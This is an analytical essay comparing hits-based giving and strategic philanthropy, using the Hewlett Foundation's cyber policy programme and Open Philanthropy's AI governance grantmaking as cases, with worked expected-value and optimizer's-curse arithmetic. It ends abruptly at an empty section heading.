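# Hits-based giving and strategic philanthropy as ways to fund a new policy field

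## The two funding models and the fields they were applied to

Hits-based giving and strategic philanthropy are two ways for a charitable funder to decide what to fund. In hits-based giving, the funder backs many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few very large successes to justify the whole portfolio. In strategic philanthropy, the funder defines its goals, chooses an evidence-based way to reach them, and monitors progress to correct course as needed. The difference matters most when there is little evidence, as is normal in a new policy field.

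Two American funders each entered a new policy field. The Hewlett Foundation launched a programme on cybersecurity policy in 2014. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, began funding work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2015.

### Foundations, grants and young fields

A grant-making foundation holds private money, often one family's, and gives it to other organisations to spend on a public purpose. Its legal duties in the United States are fairly light. Each year it must file a return with the tax authorities and pay out roughly five percent of its investments. It has no customers or voters to answer to. A company that never turns a profit eventually closes, as Coefficient Giving (2025) observed, but nothing similar takes money away from a funder that chooses badly.

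Some grants pay for a particular project, while others are general support that the recipient may spend as it judges best. A program officer looks for recipients, argues for them inside the foundation and reads their reports afterwards. Eli Sugarman, a former State Department official with a law degree, had that job at Hewlett. He managed its cyber programme, which was then a five-year, $65 million effort, according to USENIX's short biography *Eli Sugarman*. In a field with few other funders, one program officer's judgement strongly influences who can make a career in it.

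An established policy field has people who know the subject, places that employ them, journals where they argue and officials who will talk to them. A new field lacks all of these, and each gap keeps the others from being filled. Graduate students don't specialise in a subject without jobs, and universities and think tanks don't create jobs that nobody will pay for. Journals need authors and referees. A second funder looking for a good organisation to support finds none and leaves. Field building means paying for the people, organisations, training and connections needed to work on a subject, rather than for one policy result. The Hewlett Foundation's *The Cyber Initiative* describes how the foundation's cyber programme invested in a core set of expert institutions, a supply of trained people, and organisations that could explain cyber policy to a wider audience.

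*Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser's review of Open Philanthropy's grants from around the end of 2020, describes a case from 1991 that shows what a mature field makes possible. As the Soviet Union was collapsing, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it on who would control the Soviet arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief two senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and later that year the senators introduced a bill that Carter had helped to draft. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

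Muehlhauser tells the story only to show that technology governance can matter a great deal. But it also shows that the two foundations could draw on expertise they did not have to pay to develop. Nuclear strategy already had specialists who had decades of scholarship behind them and were respected in Washington, so a modest sum could bring the right people together within months. In a field without such specialists, the same sum would have produced a report at best.

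### Strategic philanthropy

The best-known advocate of strategic philanthropy is Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation. A Stanford colleague who replied to him in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* (SSIR) called him its primary architect. *Strategic Philanthropy and its Discontents*, Brest's essay for a Stanford symposium in March 2015, defines the model in three parts. Donors "articulate and seek to achieve clearly defined goals". They look for a route to those goals that the evidence supports and follow it, either themselves or through their grantees. Donors and grantees both "monitor progress toward outcomes", judge whether they have succeeded, and correct course.

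Brest likens a strategy to a flight plan, which lets a pilot check milestones along the way, but only once somebody has picked the destination. A donor may care about opera, malaria or the climate, and strategic philanthropy provides no way to judge which is the better goal.

*The Role of Evaluation in Strategic Philanthropy* (Holley and Carr 2014) describes how the Walton Family Foundation, where Holley and Carr worked, practiced strategic philanthropy. Staff begin with a theory of change, an account of how particular spending is supposed to lead to particular changes. They then find grantees who share the aim and agree on measures of success with them before paying out any money. One target for a grant for new charter schools in Boston was that at least 90 percent of the high schools' graduates would go on to college. Staff use the results to decide what to do next. When Walton's economic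 development work in the Mississippi Delta kept missing its targets, staff investigated, concluded that the approach was unlikely to succeed there, and recommended a different one.

A funder can count a Boston school's graduates, but a three-year-old policy field has very little to count. Brest acknowledges that some of philanthropy's most important problems are hard to quantify. His examples are global warming and marriage equality, where neither the benefits nor the odds of success can be reduced to numbers. In such cases, he asks only that funders make a habit of weighing potential benefit, likelihood of success and cost, without claiming to calculate them.

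The Hewlett Foundation calls its version of strategic philanthropy outcome-focused philanthropy. Once staff have identified a problem, they ask what the goal is, how grants and other efforts will achieve it, and how they will know if they are succeeding. Each strategy has outcomes, tripwires (warning signs fixed in advance) and implementation markers (interim events or activities that show whether the work is on course). Staff assess these every year as part of the budget, though the foundation says it is wary of making "a fetish of quantifying". The foundation also limits how long program staff may serve, to guard against confirmation bias, and relies on outside evaluators.

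Critics of the general approach think this wariness seldom lasts once foundations have to set budgets. William Schambra of the Hudson Institute, whose case Holley and Carr summarise, argues that strategic funders mistake measurement for knowledge, and that grantees avoid the hardest problems because they fear having to report failure. The second charge deserves to be taken seriously in a new field, where nearly all the problems are hard and grantees who report honestly will often have no measurable results yet. Holley and Carr think the critics exaggerate, though they concede that foundations don't have all the answers.

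### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, argued for hits-based giving in an April 2016 essay. He borrowed the idea from venture capital, where investors expect most companies in a portfolio to fail and a few to produce nearly all the returns. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would consider work with a more than 90 percent chance of failure if its expected value (the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability) was high enough.

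Karnofsky supported his argument with historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on crop yields that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution. According to one historian, Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States spent years funding a legal movement that changed the American legal profession, though nobody could have predicted its success. Karnofsky suggested that one such success could make up for many failures.

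A portfolio of long shots could pay off, but Karnofsky's examples don't show that it usually does. They are all successes, and working out the average return would also require the failures, which tend not to be recorded. Karnofsky qualified his claims accordingly. He also warned that his examples showed how large an effect philanthropy can have, whether or not the effect was good.

He concluded from those cases that a funder seeking the next great success should not adopt a rule that would have excluded past ones. Several respectable rules fail this test. A hits-based funder does not require strong evidence or a high probability of success before giving, and it does not defer to expert opinion, though it should know what the experts think. Karnofsky wanted the funder to rely on judgement instead. It looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable. It hires people who know a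 subject deeply, keeps the number of decision-makers small, and backs strong leaders with few conditions. He admitted that this approach would often look overconfident and underinformed from outside, and that sometimes it would be.

Strategic philanthropists, like hits-based funders, can back long shots. Brest writes that a large enough potential benefit can justify great cost even when success is unlikely. Hits-based funders can also measure progress. Coefficient Giving, for example, tracks the prevalence of lead in spices and paint as part of its work on lead poisoning.

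The two models disagree mainly about what the funder must settle before giving money. Brest leaves the choice of cause to the donor's passions, and strategy begins afterwards. Coefficient Giving regards the choice of cause as the most important decision a philanthropist makes and devotes much of its research to it. Within a cause, however, the strategic funder settles more in advance. It wants an explicit plan for reaching the goal, with milestones, while the hits-based funder will often pay a promising person to work out the plan. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, warns in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) against a "strategic funder" trap, in which the funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. A strategic philanthropist might reply that a funder without a stated plan has no good way to tell when its work is off track.

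### The two funders

William Hewlett, co-founder of the electronics company Hewlett-Packard, and his wife Flora started the Hewlett Foundation in 1966. The foundation is funded by its investments, which can gain or lose more in a year than it gives in grants. Hewlett Foundation's *2023 Audited Financials* (2024) record a net investment loss of about $1.4 billion in 2022 and a net gain of about $1.2 billion in 2023. At the end of 2024, the foundation held about $13.9 billion. It awarded $631 million in grants that year, according to Hewlett Foundation's *About Us*, and nearly three-fourths of that was flexible funding, which doesn't fit well with the picture of strategic philanthropists as micromanagers.

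Amber Miller has been the foundation's president since September 2024. She runs it under a board whose members, according to tax data published by ProPublica, are unpaid and include members of the Hewlett family. Some of the foundation's programmes have run for decades. Others are initiatives with an end date, as the cyber programme was.

Open Philanthropy had no comparable endowment. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook and Asana co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that for most of the organisation's history, its people worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to giving away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes,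 and by November 2025 the organisation had helped them give more than $4 billion.

In 2016 a grant needed the approval of both Karnofsky and Tuna. The longer-term plan was to let the best-informed staff member in each cause largely set that cause's strategy and choose its grants. Hewlett's board, by contrast, reviews strategies through advisory committees, yearly "deep dive" sessions and the budget.

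Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Outsiders had treated it and Good Ventures as the same thing, but staff now wanted other donors too, so they turned each internal programme into a fund that outside donors can join. The word "open" had also lost some of its meaning, since staff had stopped publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, an early practice that they said did not scale. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors, so about four-fifths of the money still came from the couple behind Good Ventures.

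### AI governance around 2015

Muehlhauser uses "AI governance" to mean the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions (not just governments) that will shape how the development and use of AI affects society. The term covers both research into what good governance would be and attempts to get companies and governments to adopt it.

Open Philanthropy's interest was narrower than the definition. It wanted better outcomes from "transformative AI", software that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Muehlhauser reported that even at the end of 2020, relatively few people in AI governance shared this focus. He thought their reasons understandable, because the issues were speculative, lay beyond most organisations' planning horizon, and might be impossible to make progress on until later. He also could not say which intermediate goals were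 worth pursuing. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might shift development to countries with lower standards. A funder in that position has trouble with the second of Hewlett's questions, since it cannot yet say how its grants would achieve the goal. Muehlhauser chose to fund field building and research into which intermediate goals to pursue, and he explicitly cited hits-based giving as the reason for accepting that this work might achieve nothing.

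Five years earlier there had been even less. Berger recalls that when the funding began, very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about risks from rapid AI progress, and a shortage of talent and strategic clarity held the work back. The early money went mainly to training programmes and new research centres. No head-count supports his account, and the funder now claims to have "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security, which gives it some reason to describe the early field as tiny. Still, the details Berger gives are consistent with his account. MATS is now a large training scheme for AI safety researchers, but the programme it grew out of was still a student side project in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

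### Why the comparison runs through cybersecurity

A clean test would compare two AI governance programmes, one from each funder, but Hewlett ran none of comparable size in those years. Its nearest equivalent is the Cyber Initiative, which ran from 2014 to 2023 and faced a similar problem, with a technology outpacing the supply of people who understood both it and government.

Hewlett opened the initiative with $20 million in 2014 and later that year added $45 million for cyber policy centres at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford. The foundation committed to five years of funding, then extended the work for another five. By the end it had given more than $160 million to over 100 grantees. Its stated aim was to leave behind a field that could sustain itself. Digital Watch's *William and Flora Hewlett Foundation*, an outside profile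 from the initiative's middle years, listed AI among the emerging technologies the initiative was meant to address, and some of the institutions Hewlett supported later took up AI policy.

The two cases differ in ways that limit the comparison. Cyber attacks happened daily in 2014, and governments and companies already employed people to deal with them, whereas transformative AI was a forecast. Hewlett planned its exit, while Open Philanthropy stayed and grew. If one field proved more durable than the other, the funding model would be only one of several possible causes, so the comparison is better evidence of how each funder handled a given decision than of which model is better.

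Hewlett has since entered AI directly. On 16 July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced an Emerging Technology and Security Initiative, which aims to provide $100 million through 2031 for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. That February it had announced $10 million in exploratory grants to recipients including Stanford's Hoover Institution and Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security, and it planned another $10 million for the rest of the year. The priorities are to protect critical infrastructure from AI-enabled threats, reduce the security risks of the technologies themselves, and help governments write rules for them. The foundation says the initiative builds on the Cyber Initiative, and Sugarman, who has returned to Hewlett, is leading the start-up phase. At about $20 million a year across three technologies, the new initiative is only slightly larger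 than the cyber programme was. It is far smaller than Coefficient Giving's AI work, where the technical safety team alone gave $157 million in 2025. Because the new initiative is less than three months old, only the finished cyber programme has a record to examine.

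## Estimating what a grant is worth before making it

Suppose a funder can make one of two $1 million grants. One will certainly prevent 500 deaths. The other has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Karnofsky used this example in 2016 to explain hits-based giving. He regarded the two grants as equally promising because each has an expected value of 500 deaths prevented. From 2007, staff at the Hewlett Foundation ranked possible grants with a formula that would also have rated the two equally, because it gives a small chance of a large benefit the same weight as a certain but proportionately smaller one.

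Both models start from expected value, but they differ on where a funder gets the numbers and what it should do when nobody can supply good ones.

### Hewlett's expected return, 2007 to 2009

In early 2007 Hewlett looked for a programme whose decisions were hard to quantify, to test the limits of a new method. Its Global Development Program, which spent more than $60 million a year on reducing poverty, volunteered. The programme's options were as different as road-building in east Africa, tutoring in India and freedom of information in Mexico. The Population Program followed, and made the calculation one step in a longer process called outcome-focused grantmaking. In 2008 the Environment Program applied all the planning steps to conservation in the North American West. The consultancy Redstone Strategy Group worked with all three programmes. The Hewlett Foundation's *Doing good today and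 better tomorrow* (2009) describes the three trials and is fairly open about what went wrong.

Staff began by choosing an outcome and a way to measure it. Global Development settled on the number and wellbeing of people living on less than $2 a day, a compromise between describing poverty fully and being able to measure it. It then cut a list of 95 countries to 16 where need was great and conditions looked workable. Those 16 were home to 40 percent of the world's 2.9 billion poor people.

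Next, staff built a logic model, a diagram that traces the path from each possible grant to the goal. The Population Program added this step, and drawing the diagram forced its staff to argue about questions they could otherwise have left vague, such as whether teen births or teen pregnancies mattered more.

The next step was to interview experts. The two earlier programmes had done this ad hoc, but the Environment Program adapted the Delphi method, in which panel members answer questions separately, discuss the answers together and answer again. Few people understood both a particular issue and the whole region, so the programme split the work. Specialists in oil and gas, for example, estimated the benefit, likelihood of success and cost of particular energy policies. A different group, with experience of the whole West, then discussed the results and ranked the strategies. During the interviews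 the experts came to agree that fuel standards and energy efficiency should rank lower, because both were already on the national climate agenda and needed Hewlett's money less.

With these estimates in hand, staff could calculate the expected return:

Expected return = (benefit in a perfect world × likelihood of success × the philanthropy's contribution) ÷ cost

*Profiles of Eight Integrated Cost Approaches* (Tuan 2008), a survey for the Gates Foundation, explains the terms. The benefit in a perfect world is what the work would achieve if everything went to plan. The likelihood of success accounts for the risk of a mistaken strategy, a grantee that fails or bad luck. The philanthropy's contribution is the share of the result the foundation can take credit for, given how much of the money it provides and how essential that money is. Cost includes overheads as well as grants.

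Hewlett assessed more than 100 categories this way, including a $30 million, eight-year effort to make government in Nigeria more transparent. The money would pay for work such as monitoring budgets and tracking public spending. Staff used research across countries to estimate that Hewlett and other funders could double the incomes of about 8 million Nigerians living on less than $2 a day. They put the likelihood of success at 25 percent and Hewlett's contribution at 10 percent. Multiplying the three figures gives 200,000 people, or about 6,700 per $1 million.

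*Calculated Impact*, an article by Brest, Hal Harvey and Kelvin Low in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, explains the reasoning behind the inputs. Hewlett expected to provide less than 5 percent of the total effort, but staff credited it with 10 percent because they thought its leadership would bring in others. Using 5 percent would have halved the expected return. The article also calculates that doubling an average income of $644 for ten years adds $6,440 per person, which for 200,000 people comes to about $43 for each dollar Hewlett spent.

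The last planning problem was to choose a portfolio, because the grants with the highest individual returns would not always meet every target. The Environment Program wanted to protect 358 ecosystems and species, some of them in places like California's Central Valley, where land is expensive and mostly private. Buying land there would never rank among the ten best bargains, but without it the program would miss its targets for some of those habitats. Staff therefore divided 1.5 billion acres into 12,000 parcels, scored each for how intact it was, and used a computer model to find the cheapest set of grants that met the targets. The resulting plan had 16 strategies for land, 12 for water and 8 for energy development, plus 10 interventions to build lasting support for conservation. When staff varied the assumptions, the core strategies stayed much the same. Outside experts, the board, other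 funders and major grantees then reviewed the plan, and staff revised some of the estimates.

### What the calculation left out

Western conservation was unusually well suited to the method because public mapping data let staff model threats to land cheaply and accurately. The other two programmes had no similar data, and the Hewlett Foundation reported that they often could not model investments well enough to produce comparable and credible estimates, which made it harder to set targets. It also conceded that the causes of change in human communities are often beyond even the best research universities, let alone a program officer deciding on a grant.

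Tuan lists further limits. Likelihood of success and the philanthropy's contribution are both subjective, and together they can change the estimate greatly. If the Nigerian figures had been 5 percent and 2 percent, for example, the return would have fallen from 6,700 people per $1 million to about 270. The method also ignored interdependencies between grants, which is a serious gap in a new policy field, where a training programme and jobs for its graduates are each worth little without the other. Both grants could look poor when scored separately, even if they would be excellent together.

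The formula also counts failure as zero, although some policy work could make things worse. This weakness matters more for AI governance than for bed nets or wilderness. Muehlhauser calls the problem "sign uncertainty". In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of producing nothing, so each expected unit costs $25,000. A hypothetical variation shows the effect of possible harm. If the same grant had a 25 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 15 percent chance of doing equal harm, its expected value would drop from 40 units to 10, and the cost would rise to $100,000 a unit. Muehlhauser wrote that such uncertainty was often enough for Open Philanthropy not to prioritise a goal.

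Brest and his co-authors said the Nigerian estimate had a huge margin of error and called the whole exercise speculative. They still defended it, arguing that a rough estimate is the funder's best guess and that having to produce one makes staff state their assumptions and admit the risks. The second argument seems stronger to me, because a colleague can dispute a written figure of 25 percent much more easily than a program officer's enthusiasm.

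The Hewlett Foundation came to put less weight on the expected return estimate itself. In *Outcome Focused Grantmaking* (2012), it described the process as "not a formula, let alone a panacea". According to the guide, a programme would in theory give its whole budget to the activity with the highest expected return. In practice, programmes funded a mix, partly because activities depend on each other and partly because a grantee can only use so much money well. The guide also added an early check on whether a field has the institutions to carry out a strategy. A few years later, Brest recommended expected return as a "mindset".

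The 2009 paper made a partial exception for new fields. When a foundation is helping to build a field and nobody yet knows the best strategies, the Hewlett Foundation suggested letting grantees take the lead, with room to pursue "promising but unproven strategies". Seven years later, Karnofsky recommended much the same approach, but as the normal way to work.

### Karnofsky's case for long shots

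Karnofsky objected to requiring strong evidence because producing it usually takes a long and well-funded effort. A funder that insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored and paid for, so its own money is less likely to make a large difference. Attempts to influence policy are also hard to test in any way that predicts whether the next one will work.

He rejected requiring a high probability of success for a related reason. A funder usually needs strong evidence before it can honestly claim that a grant will probably have a large effect, so this requirement would usually demand strong evidence too. At a public event in June 2017, he said of the early funding for the Green Revolution, "If they had had a proof, the proof would have been wrong" (GiveWell, 2017).

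He also thought foundations were well placed to take such risks. Governments and investors generally have more money, but they have to make a profit or justify their work to a wide audience. A foundation can wait decades for a result, or support work whose importance only a specialist would recognise.

A funder still needs a way to choose among long shots. Instead of doing a full calculation, Karnofsky considered the best and worst plausible cases. The best case, in which a project achieves all its long-term aims, is a rough measure of its importance. The worst case shows how much damage the project could do if it were misguided, and so how much checking it needs first. Unlike Hewlett's formula, this method at least accounts for possible harm.

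In internal write-ups, Open Philanthropy still asked program officers to predict what a grant would achieve and with what probability. But Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, who approved the grants, did not have to be convinced every time. About half of a program officer's grants, by value, were supposed to be ones the two would have made themselves after hearing the case. Another 40 percent could be grants whose logic they could imagine accepting if they knew more, and the last 10 percent could be grants that made no sense to them.

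The organisation also tried comparing grants against a common benchmark. *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky, 2016) described one based on giving cash directly to extremely poor people. For grants that mainly benefited Americans, this meant looking for more than $100 of economic benefit per dollar. By the end of 2016, Karnofsky had lost confidence in the benchmark because the value of many grants depended on questions he could not settle, such as how much the far future matters and how to weigh animals against people. He thought his updated view had "very limited usefulness for deciding on particular grants".

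Hewlett had already fixed its goal but struggled to find good enough inputs for the calculation. Open Philanthropy was also trying to choose between goals, which made the calculation even harder, so it relied less on the result and more on the judgment of informed people.

### Why a portfolio needs many bets

At the 2017 event Karnofsky said a hits-based funder might make ten bets and be "totally fine" if nine had no impact, as long as the tenth made up for the rest. The odds that a given bet succeeds are lower than one in ten.

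If a funder makes ten independent grants that each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of at least one success, the funder needs 22 such grants, because 0.9^22 is just under 0.1. If each grant has only a 5 percent chance, it needs 45.

Karnofsky used the same arithmetic when considering whether to save money for later. He imagined four independent developments, each with a 10 percent chance of revealing a use for the money five times as good as GiveWell's top charities. The chance that at least one would do so was 34 percent.

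The calculation depends heavily on the grants being independent, because grants that share one assumption can all fail together. It also doesn't estimate how large a hit will be. At a 10 percent success rate, a success has to be worth more than ten times the cost of a grant for the portfolio to come out ahead.

### Why the best-looking grant is usually overrated

A funder can make plenty of independent bets and still lose if its estimates are too high. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky explained why estimates like these tend to be too high. A restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, because three reviews are weak evidence and the restaurant is probably closer to average than its score suggests. Karnofsky wanted donors to treat rough estimates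 of a charity's value the same way, by starting with a prior (what they would expect of such a grant before seeing the estimate) and moving away from it only as far as the estimate's reliability justifies.

Here is an illustration with numbers. Suppose that grants of some type are worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. A program officer estimates that one particular grant is worth 10, but the estimate is rough, with a standard error of 3. If both the prior and the error follow a normal distribution, the best combined guess is an average of the two figures, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its spread. The prior's variance is 1 and the estimate's is 9, so the prior gets nine times the weight:

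(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.9

The funder should treat the grant as worth 1.9. A less exciting grant with an estimated value of 4 and a standard error of 1 would be treated as worth 2.5, so it would be the better choice.

The correction is larger for extravagant claims. GiveWell considers a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate equal to X with an error as large as X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), which falls as X rises above 1. Karnofsky had in mind, among others, donors who argued that charities working against human extinction must be the best choice at "any imaginable probability of success".

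Choosing among many grants makes the problem worse. Even if a funder's estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, the ones at the top of its list will tend to be there partly because they are too high. Smith and Winkler formally described this effect, the optimizer's curse, in 2006. In an extreme case, suppose 100 possible grants are all worth 1, and the estimate of each has a standard error of 3. On average the highest estimate will be about 8.5, but the funder that picks that grant will get something worth 1. Selecting an estimate for being high therefore gives a reason to think it is too high, even if Brest and his co-authors were right that there is no reason in advance to think an expected return estimate will be too high or too low.

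Hits-based funders are probably more exposed to the optimizer's curse than Hewlett was, because they deliberately look for the largest imaginable upside in subjects where estimates are roughest. Avoiding formulas does not help much. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell research analyst, points out that the problem also arises when people compare causes informally, because they are still picking whatever looks best under uncertainty.

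One good reply on behalf of hits-based giving is that the prior in the illustration almost rules out hits. On a normal curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a grant truly worth 10 is nine standard deviations above average. If a few grants really are worth vastly more than the rest, the correction should be milder. For example, if the funder thinks in multiples, with a typical grant at 1, and considers its estimate exactly as uncertain as its prior, a claimed tenfold return shrinks to a little over threefold, which may still be worth funding.

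The other reply is that nobody has the right prior. Coverage Critic argues that the correction works for organisations with long records of both estimated and actual results, but that novel causes have no such records. Karnofsky dealt with this by relying on intuition, which he thought drew on far more information than he could write down. Coverage Critic agrees that intuitions deserve attention but argues that they are not a probability distribution, so calling the process Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is.

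I think that criticism is right about the mathematics, but the practical advice still holds. A funder can know that it should lower its estimate of an exciting proposal's value without knowing by how much. Coverage Critic recommends favouring grants that look good from several different points of view, asking experts who think differently from the funder, and funding some work whose results the funder can observe. Hewlett's two groups of experts partly served that purpose. Karnofsky also wanted staff to seek out opposing views, but he wanted very few people to make the final decision, which leaves fewer chances to catch an error they share.

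In 2016 he worried that unconventional work might look extremely cost-effective to him because he was "misguided in a fundamental way". He doubted that he could put a useful probability on that, so he preferred to hedge by dividing the money between conventional and unconventional causes.

### Two precedents from policy

The argument for long shots depends on some evidence that policy hits occur. Two of Karnofsky's best examples, crop research and the contraceptive pill, were scientific projects. For policy, he relied on Steven Teles's account of the conservative legal movement in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*. On Karnofsky's reading of Teles, the movement's donors changed the legal profession and also raised the intellectual standing of political conservatism in general.

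Critics of measurement also use this example. Bruce Sievers, a former foundation director, cited the rise of the conservative agenda among changes that "lie beyond any calculations of 'return on investment'". Brest and his co-authors agreed that it would be a tragic error for a donor to distort its mission in search of measurable results, but replied that they had seen no sign of foundations doing so and that most of the field resisted measuring anything.

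The conservative legal movement is a reasonable precedent for building a policy field, since its donors funded people and ideas well before any particular victory. It is weaker evidence that such funding does good, since someone who dislikes what conservative lawyers achieved would count the movement as a very large loss.

The Nunn-Lugar programme has a clearer benefit. Muehlhauser notes that the Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over 600 metric tons of fissile material when it began to break up. By 2013, the programme had eliminated 926 intercontinental missiles as well as the warheads. Nunn later said that the foundation-funded report had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators.

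It is harder to say how much credit the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations deserve for this. Ash Carter, who briefed the senators, and William Perry later recalled that Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. Hewlett's formula is useful here because it separates the philanthropy's contribution from the benefit. If some version of the bill was coming anyway, the foundations deserve credit only for making it better, faster or easier to pass. It would be a mistake to credit them with all 7,600 warheads, but even a small share of so large a result could justify paying for a task force and a report.

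I also doubt that Nunn-Lugar was much of a long shot. The danger was obvious, the experts already existed and two influential senators were interested. A strategic funder could have written down a goal, a plan for reaching it and a decent probability of success. The case shows that a modest grant can contribute to a very large policy result, but it doesn't show that a funder has to accept a 90 percent chance of failure to get one.

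Both precedents suffer from survivorship bias, as Karnofsky's other examples do, because few people write about task forces whose reports went unread. Karnofsky said in 2017 that he was sure there were "lots of failures for each success", but the value of the approach depends on how many. Suppose each hit is worth 100 times the cost of a grant, and a historian finds three of them. Donors would have got back three times what they spent if they made 100 such grants, but lost 70 percent of it if they made 1,000. The historian couldn't tell which had happened from the three successes alone.

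To find the real success rate, a researcher would have to follow every policy grant that a group of foundations made in a given year, such as 1985, including the ones that failed. Until someone does that, funders have good historical reason not to rule out long shots in policy, but very little evidence to help them decide how much to spend on them.

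## Deciding how broadly to define the field

The chance that 22 long shots all fail depends on how much they have in common, which a funder largely determines when it decides what its field includes. Cyber policy can mean just protecting computer networks or everything governments do about the internet, and Hewlett chose the broad definition. Open Philanthropy defined AI governance narrowly, as preparation for AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, though the term can also cover rules for software that screens job applicants.

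### Hewlett's broad definition

In *A Proposed Cyber Initiative*, Garcia, Steinbach and Kramer (2014) asked Hewlett's board for $4 million a year for five years. Their interviews had found plenty of activity on cybersecurity, but so little coordination that they hesitated to call it a field. People couldn't agree on what to call it. Government officials said "cybersecurity", technical experts preferred "computer security", and many companies used "information security" or "infosec". Some of these differences reflected disagreement about whether spies, hackers or foreign companies were the main threat. A funder that adopted one group's vocabulary would probably have adopted some of its priorities too.

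Privacy was the obvious candidate for a narrower focus. Edward Snowden had exposed the surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency the year before, and the few independent advocacy groups working on cyber issues, such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, mostly worked on privacy. Garcia and colleagues thought it was too soon to say how to balance privacy against security, so for the time being they wanted to treat privacy as one consideration among many rather than as the "principal lens".

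They also decided against organising the work around the worst case, the all-out cyberwar that the press liked to write about. They thought only six countries and a few very sophisticated criminals could launch an attack that damaging. They believed less dramatic incidents that added up to serious harm gave a better picture of the problem.

By November 2017, Hewlett's definition of the field had become broad enough to cover internet governance, encryption, surveillance, privacy and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike), as well as computer security in the usual sense, according to a budget memo described in Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023). The foundation was also explicitly agnostic about policy outcomes, as Digital Watch noted, and wanted only a field that could produce good analysis and debate. It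 could therefore fund both a cryptographer who opposed police access to encrypted messages and a former prosecutor who wanted it.

Hewlett's goal was the field itself, so this position is consistent with strategic philanthropy, which is supposed to start with a clearly defined goal. The foundation could count institutions and graduates without deciding what any of them should recommend. But it was not entirely neutral, because it treated privacy as one consideration among many, and someone who regards privacy as a basic right would not accept that.

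Informing Change, the consultancy that Hewlett hired to evaluate the finished programme, concluded that the broad definition had let potential grantees see themselves as part of the work while continuing in their own specialities. Most grantees thought the foundation had made a significant difference. The evaluators agreed and gave three main reasons: Hewlett had chosen to fund work across the whole domain, it was one of the few funders in the field and one of the largest, and it gave grantees help other than money.

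This evidence favours breadth, but it is not especially strong. The evaluators mainly interviewed Hewlett's staff, consultants, grantees and fellow funders, and they had no narrower programme for comparison. A large funder in a field with little other money would probably have made a difference however it defined the field.

Hewlett defined its field broadly enough to adapt when the subject changed. Its founding memo was about attacks on networks, but the foundation later funded Georgetown University's CyberAI programme without having to redefine the field. The drawback of this flexibility was that the money was spread thin, as evaluators found in 2016.

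### Open Philanthropy's narrow purpose

Open Philanthropy put its work on AI in the part of its portfolio motivated by longtermism, the view that decisions today should give great weight to effects on people in the far future. It therefore cared far more about events that could change the long-run course of civilisation than about harms that society could later repair. Muehlhauser explained in 2020 that the organisation's work on transformative AI was meant especially to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

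He defined transformative AI by its effects, so the focus did not depend on a particular technology or on machines becoming more intelligent than people. Even quite limited systems might qualify in the worst case, such as a nuclear war that began because the United States and Russia had automated key parts of their nuclear command. He thought this scenario was unlikely and possibly not typical of the risks his team would work on.

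Size and neglect were both reasons for the focus. In their 2025 essay *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen later attributed the neglect to companies' comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in preventing the worst outcomes, which leave a gap for philanthropy to fill.

Tighter regulation was not the only goal that Muehlhauser was unsure about. He also could not say whether speeding up AI development would be good or bad. Faster economic growth might make politics less of a fight over fixed resources, but faster development would also leave less time to build safeguards. He had no concrete list of intermediate goals, because his views were still changing too much. The grants that followed from this uncertainty were of four kinds:

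- research on how AI might develop and which intermediate goals would help, including grants to GovAI, a research centre on AI governance
- research and advocacy for the few goals that already looked helpful, such as better ways to be confident that an advanced system will behave as intended
- field building, including scholarships and career advice
- training and advice for governments and companies, through grantees such as the Wilson Center, which ran AI seminars for congressional staff

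A grantee did not have to care about transformative AI. Muehlhauser expected to fund a lot of work on more immediate and tractable problems, as long as it had a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome, so the focus excluded less than it might seem to. Open Philanthropy funded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) for its advice on issues such as technological competition between great powers. Hewlett defined its field differently but also funded CSET, as one of the think tanks it wanted to make lasting centres of cyber policy.

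### What the call that closed in January 2026 would fund

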